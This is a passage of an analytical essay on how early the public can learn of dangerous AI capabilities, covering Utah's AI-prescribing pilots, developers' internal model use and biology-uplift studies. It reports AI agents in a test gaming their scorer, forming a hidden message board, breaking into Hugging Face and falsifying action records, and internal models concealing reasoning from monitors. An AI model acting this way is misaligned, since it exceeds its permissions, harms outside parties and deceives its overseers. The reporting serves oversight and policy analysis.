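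Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between transport and social media. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, while researchers still dispute what harm social media does. Medical AI falls somewhere between the two. The sepsis model's failures weren't visible in individual cases, and researchers found them only by comparing thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients.

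### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has produced a different kind of record by waiving its rules in return for data. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI system issues first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can't prescribe pills and chooses from a list of pre-approved treatments, based on photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions.

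Human oversight loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- For about the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, the first stage would produce about four disagreements, too few to show much of a pattern. If physicians found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same rule as before. If they had still found none by the end of the second stage, after about 600 patients, it could be as high as 0.5%.

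Sampling then makes rare errors harder to find. Public accounts of Nolla's pilot don't give its sample size, but an earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, is due to check about 10% of prescriptions at random in its last stage, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the AI system made the same mistake with m patients, the chance that such a sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which is 10% for one patient, 65% for ten and about 90% for 22. Those odds are acceptable for acne cream, but with a drug that could kill, the state would presumably want to find the mistake well before the 22nd patient.

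Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It started in January 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still checked every request. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For six or seven of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal and the physician disagreed.

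Doctors also disagree with one another. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with their colleagues, and that the system tended to be overcautious. The state removed one drug from the list. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

Companies in these pilots send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy monthly data on safety and adverse events under its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office also expects a public report every quarter showing how often the AI and human reviewers disagree and, for comparison, how often humans disagree with each other. It publishes its agreement with each company, with confidential parts removed. No software company or trading firm routinely discloses anything comparable about its AI systems.

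The head of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues still learned of the first pilot only when it launched, from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In March, 11 board members asked the state to stop it. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The state did involve the board in planning Nolla's pilot.

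The pilots also show how much the slow pace of medical AI depends on political decisions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Utah is following the gradual path they describe, since it began with acne and repeat prescriptions and kept physicians involved.

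### Which failures the public would see

Failures are easier to see in medicine and driverless cars than in any other sector covered so far, but some types are easier to see than others.

| Type of failure | Example | How well public records reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden physical harm | A car hits a cyclist | Very well |
| Repeated bad behaviour in public | Cars block ambulances | Well, but mostly through complaints |
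| Harm by omission | A model misses sepsis | Poorly, until someone compares its output with what happened to patients |
| Very rare disaster | A crash that kills many people | Poorly, because there are too few cases |
| An ability that the work never uses | Breaking into a network | Not at all |

Places that adopt AI later can get good lead time on dangers within the sector. Waymo's cars have driven 92 million miles in Phoenix and under 9 million in Atlanta, so Atlanta's officials can learn from Phoenix's problems while their city still has few driverless cars. Other states could learn about AI prescribing from Utah's pilot programs in the same way.

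These sectors mostly fail the condition of precedence for capabilities that are dangerous outside them. A hospital that waits for an AI system to become almost perfectly reliable will start using it years after criminals do, because criminals lose little when an attempt fails. By then, even a carefully kept hospital safety record is too late to serve as a warning that the system can do harm. Faster approval would shorten the delay, but medicine would have to adopt new models almost as soon as they appeared to get ahead of attackers.

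The AI used in these sectors also has little overlap with AI that could be dangerous. Software that reads scans can't write an exploit, and a driving system can't help anyone make a weapon. Accident records from these sectors, however open, therefore provide no evidence about those dangers. Millions of safe miles are good evidence about driverless cars, but they don't show whether a language model can attack a power station.

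The overlap may grow as medicine moves from specialised software to chatbots built on general-purpose models. Patients talk to Doctronic's system in ordinary language, and some people will try to trick it into renewing prescriptions for drugs they shouldn't have. Attackers use similar tricks to get past the safeguards of more dangerous models. The pilot's status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that no one had reported a serious safety incident in about three months of use. Outside testers who attacked the system did find potential weaknesses.

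## AI developers as the first users of their own models

The company that builds an AI model can start using it at once, while hospitals usually wait until it has worked well elsewhere. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it ever releases them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced models internally first, and thought that some might never be released.

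Developers therefore meet the condition of precedence better than any other sector, since their staff can come across a dangerous ability before any customer or criminal has the model. The overlap is also large, because developers use their models to write code, test hacking skills and help train later models, and a system would need much the same skills to escape human control. It is much less certain that outsiders would learn of such an ability in time.

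### Why developers come first

All four drivers of early adoption favour the developer. Its scarcest and most valuable workers are its AI researchers, and a model that does part of their work can help them finish the next model sooner. A rough calculation shows what that might be worth. By You and Bye's figures, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about 17% a month in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. If it grew at the same rate, being a month ahead would add about $0.9 billion to its monthly revenue. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because revenue doesn't depend only on having better models.

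The developer also has all the data it needs, including its own code and the records of past experiments. Engineers can undo a bad change to the code, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to use a model internally, whereas a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a new medical device.

The adoption formula counts only the adopter's own losses from a mistake. If a model breaks out of a test and damages another company, that company bears much of the loss, so a developer may adopt sooner than everyone else would want. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar point in January 2025. A thief could steal an AI model, or the model could sabotage research, while only the developer's staff were using it. Testing just before release is therefore less suitable for an AI model than for a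 toy, which mainly endangers the child who plays with it.

AI developers use their own models heavily. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Developers also use their models for more than writing code. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's latest model had helped with its own training.

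### Fewer signs than a product

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their plans before starting.

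The internal version may also differ from the public one. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with any request, and may let these models read private code or start training runs. A developer can keep adjusting such a model without giving it a version number. Someone who has tested the public model therefore may not have tested the one the developer uses for research.

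Specialist testers see more than the public does, but often late and briefly. Some told Axios they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to keep good relations with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

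### How far ahead the internal models are

Outsiders have to wait to learn that a model exists, and then wait again to use it. Early warning depends mainly on how soon they learn about the model, while independent checks depend on how soon they can use it.

OpenAI announced its model's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025, but at the end of August it was still months away from releasing the model, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Customers had received GPT-5 instead, so they were not using the company's best model for mathematics. Outsiders learned of this ability from the announcement, months before they could examine it.

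In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but which the company had no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. The same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its possible hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

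| Model | In use inside the company by | Outsiders learned of it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | Still months away in late August 2025 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations only |
| OpenAI's research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in | 8 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Internal only, as of August 2026 |
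| Anthropic's Model 2 | Before 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned |

Where both dates are known, outsiders learned of the model two to six weeks after its developer began using it. General release came months later or not at all. These cases probably understate the typical delay, because the table cannot include models that developers never mentioned.

The same wait matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, an internal model that is L months ahead of the public one can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. AISI estimated in February that d was 4.7 months for hacking tasks. At that rate, a lead of six weeks lets the internal model complete tasks about 1.2 times as long, a lead of six months 2.4 times, and a lead of a year nearly 6 times.

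The gap may have widened during 2026. In August, Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

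Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

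The number of sources makes the general account credible, and neither company's reported response denied it. Anonymous sources can still exaggerate, and people frightened by a model have a reason to talk to journalists. The account is much weaker evidence of any particular danger, because it includes no test results that an outsider could use to judge how well these models hack or how often they deceive.

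If developers kept their best models to themselves, customers could not misuse them. But most of the remaining warning signs would also disappear, while the developers' own staff went on using the models for research.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

This matters because faster research shortens the time between any sign and the harm. It is also how Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion" would begin.

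The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

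The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

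AI is only one possible cause of faster progress, since a company can also hire more people or buy more computers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate would have been about 1.2 without it. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

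Some readers drew dramatic conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The reasoning depends on how much each advance shortens the next. Suppose that the next step of progress takes a time T, and that each later step takes r times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the total time for any number of steps never exceeds

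T / (1 − r)

With T at one year, the limit is two years if r is 0.5 and ten years if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, because each advance is harder to find than the last, there is no limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But one change of speed is not enough to estimate r, and small differences in r change the limit by years.

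Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment.

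In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term means that AI helps to build its successors.

The two statements could both be true. AI might be doing a growing share of the research while each further gain becomes harder to make, so the index would rise steadily. The company might also have changed in the weeks between them. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and executives have reasons to talk up new products. Still, the company was assessing itself, whereas outsiders examined Anthropic.

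AI is probably speeding up research at one leading developer, by a factor that could be as low as 1.3 or as high as three. The evidence about the industry as a whole is weaker. Outsiders cannot reliably judge a developer's pace of research from the share of its code that AI writes, because that share is high both at the developer that reported a steady pace and at the one that METR thinks has doubled its pace.

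Anthropic also set the terms on which outsiders learned about it. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, though METR had the right to disclose the removal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with a private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

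The difference matters because Anthropic had set its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a twofold speed-up, if AI was plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so the public got an independent opinion 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

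### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. On 8 July, OpenAI began running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with the usual safeguards off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, and a more powerful unreleased model (Fortune, 2026).

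Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw an agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

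Within hours the agents could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

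This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than programmers had seen. The agents broke into a real company's systems without being asked, which gave warning of both their ability and their behaviour. The incident also suggests that a spot check could easily have missed the problem. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board, and someone who read ten agents' records at random would have had less than an even chance of finding one that did.

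| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the break-in begins |
| 8 July | The test starts, and agents begin to communicate |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
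| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The public learned of the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company didn't know which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The dates come mostly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

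The attack was publicly announced five days after it began, which is very quick compared with the other sectors. But that speed depended on the agents choosing a victim that used AI to monitor its systems and was willing to publish. If they had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the first sign might have been OpenAI's alert, and the public would have relied on OpenAI to disclose the attack. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to notice. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

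This warning was itself an accident, like the boiler explosions on American riverboats, and Hugging Face had no lead time. The harm to everyone else was small, since Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials. The response was fairly fast, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar breakouts about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

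METR's investigation was unusually open, but it had limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read the records of about 1,300 agents with the help of AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of the company's own systems, and it could remove information that wasn't public. METR reported that it had removed nothing else important without saying so. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about the text.

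In about 7% of the records of agents' actions that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of what it appeared to have done, always on a small scale. A developer that relies on such records to learn what its models did could be misled before any outsider is.

The break-in was one of many reported incidents. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta had disclosed a similar escape during internal testing, and that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests. According to The Decoder, METR had collected dozens more incidents from all the major companies, and wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

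### What gets out anyway

AI developers are less secretive than trading firms, because they have to impress customers, investors and possible recruits. Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from the developers.

AI developers publish system cards for new models, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which is how outsiders learned of Model 2. The reports have been uneven. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In August Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. But publishing even a weak argument lets outsiders criticise it, as METR did with the February report.

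Cotra reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, told the American stock-market regulator in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks the company had already crossed that threshold.

Some employees have also raised concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both leading companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Another researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Such testimony can show that something is wrong, but employees bound by confidentiality can seldom give details.

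Mathematical proofs are better evidence, because a reader can check one without trusting whoever produced it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two assumptions on which much of their field relied. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. One of the assumptions concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the best earlier methods took about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring other factors, that saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers. No business would have noticed the improvement, so people know of this ability only because somebody published the proof.

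Later examples were more famous. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. A computer has checked the main result.

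These proofs show that the internal models reason extremely well, but they are only indirect evidence of danger. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, so a leap in mathematics is reason to suspect that other skills have improved too. But a proof doesn't show how a model behaves when given an impossible task, and the developer decides which results to publish and when.

Several weak sources can add up to a good one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability inside a developer would show up in its published reports 40% of the time, through staff 40% of the time, through published research 30% of the time and through an outside victim 20% of the time. If these were independent, the chance of at least one sign would be

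1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 80%

which is as good as the open sector in the first section's example. But they aren't independent. A company that decided to keep quiet could stop publishing reports and proofs at the same time, and warn its staff not to talk. If only the victim's 20% remained, silence would again mean very little.

### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper list the weaknesses: the summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test results, nobody independently verifies them, and some of the law's duties apply only to models a company uses "extensively" inside the company, a term the law doesn't define. But the law protects certain employees who report dangers, so staff may be a more reliable source than the summaries.

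A quarterly summary is also slow. OpenAI's public admission came 13 days after the agents' first messages, so the whole affair could have fallen between two summaries. The duty to report critical incidents within 15 days is faster, but it isn't clear that this duty covers a break-in that happened during a test and injured nobody. Even if it does, the public would have learned nothing from such a report before 2027.

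New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, requires developers to register, and gives employees no comparable protection.

European Union rules are less clear. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". A developer whose model writes most of its code could describe that as either research or own use. The voluntary code of practice asks companies that sign it to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they must give a detailed account of the model's abilities only when they release it. For a model used only internally, a general description of their policies is enough. When a model changes, the company decides whether the change is significant enough to require a new assessment.

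A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the American government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This could give officials some lead time on a product, but it gives them none on a model like Model 2, which has no release date. The public gains little either way, since by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported.

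The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed in September, could do more to reveal dangerous capabilities in internal models. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors who could examine unreleased models could find a danger before the model is released or anyone is harmed. But the companies will be paying these auditors, whereas METR took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI. The audits can also warn other people only if the auditors may publish their findings or at least disclose, as METR could, that a company has removed some of them.

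## Biology: a danger with little early commercial use

No large industry makes dangerous viruses, so no sector's ordinary work would show that an AI system can help somebody make one. Programmers, by contrast, do search for software flaws, though they seldom exploit them. The closest skills in biology belong to a fairly small number of virologists, who mostly work for universities and governments. AI developers became alarmed in 2025 because of tests rather than anything their customers had done.

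### Where drug research and weapons overlap

Drug companies use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, choose which molecules to try, and write documents. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports OpenAI's view that the abilities behind medical progress, such as reasoning about biological data and guiding experiments, could also help people misuse biology. But most drugs are molecules that cannot reproduce, and the companies that develop them seldom handle dangerous pathogens, so their staff could use a model every day without asking the questions a weapon-maker would ask.

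People can also use an AI system without noticing that it has a dangerous ability. Drug designers normally use AI to avoid toxic molecules. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery system set to look for toxic molecules instead could generate 40,000 of them in six hours. These were designs for chemicals, not living weapons, and designing a chemical is far short of making it. Ordinary use of the system would not have revealed this ability, because someone had to ask for the opposite of what drug designers want.

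### Why ordinary use looks the same

Drug companies have good reason to use AI whether or not it could help make a weapon, so their adoption is not evidence of whether it can. A vaccine developer, for example, would ask a model the same questions about proteins before and after it became dangerous.

The questions alone may not reveal what the research is for. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the task of judging this "incredibly nuanced", since nobody announces a plan to kill everyone. Even the researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic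 or defensive research.

The rarity of attackers makes the problem worse. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them want a weapon. A filter that flags 90% of the would-be attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent researchers, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be an attacker.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote its questions, many of which include images, about practical laboratory problems and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be correct between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024, depending on the number of statements.

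The expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI or their colleagues. They averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. It outperformed 94% of the virologists, a figure that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also reports.

The strict marking makes the gap look larger than it is. If a question has seven statements and someone has an independent probability q of judging each one correctly, the chance of a fully correct answer is q⁷. The experts' score of 22% then implies that q is about 81%, and o3's 44% implies about 89%. On this rough estimate, o3 made a little over half as many errors as the experts, which is impressive but doesn't put it on a different level of skill.

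Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the Beam model as among the highest performers on the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The report adds that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, but its policy required them because it could not establish that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below a danger threshold. It had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while warning that the next ones might be different.

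The safeguards included filters that check questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The decision rested partly on a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists scores of 2.53 times the control group's for participants using Opus 4 and 1.70 times for those using the smaller Sonnet 4. A 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts had found no significant effect.

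OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the model as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but reasoned that several recent improvements, each seemingly minor, might together have brought its models to that level.

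The test results were mixed. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures. On questions about knowledge that people usually acquire only by working in the field, every model scored above 63%, a level that only the top fifth of PhD-level experts reached, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. Seven outside specialists who tried the model found that it gave some wrong details, which could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work. They thought a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement.

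Both companies explained their decisions publicly, so outsiders got the warning without any accident or unusual customer behaviour. As with the hacking tests, this depended on the developers choosing to test and publish.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Its tests showed that that year's models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer say that about its newest models, and it had launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biological questions.

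### Novices in a real laboratory

A person can know how a laboratory procedure works and still fail to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled trial so far of whether AI helps with the practical part. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

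Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. A null result is therefore about 0.67 times as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it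 had no effect (0.64/0.95), and about 0.28 times as likely if AI tripled them (0.27/0.95). This makes the trial fairly good evidence that the AI of 2025 did not greatly improve novices' chances, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

People with AI did better on the smaller measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. The researchers also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

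The models were better at giving general instructions than at specifying the right materials, and they often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those who used AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What a test score is worth

Hardly anyone expected this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, with a median forecast of a 40% success rate for the group with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%.

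| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' score on the Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 28% |
| Novices who finished the three laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast for those tasks (Parry and colleagues) | 12% | 27% |

The first row of the table comes from a study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI beat the experts' 22% on the virology test. Only ten of the study's 57 participants took the written tests, so that row depends on a few people who each answered many questions. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

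Hong and colleagues conclude that test scores may overestimate how much AI can help people in the lab. Virologists write the questions in technical language, and a virologist can recognise a bad answer. A novice may not know what to ask or which part of a fluent reply is wrong. Many scientists also think existing defences against biological weapons are good enough, according to MIT Technology Review.

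In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial defends the tests on narrower grounds. The researcher argues that when models did worse than experts, a low score was an easy way to help rule out danger, but now that models beat experts on most of the tests, a high score leaves the question open. This seems right, and it means that critics and testers disagree less than they appear to.

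The researcher also warns against treating the trial as conclusive. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. The trial tested only novices, and a team of experts might gain more. Four leading models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended, so they described older AI.

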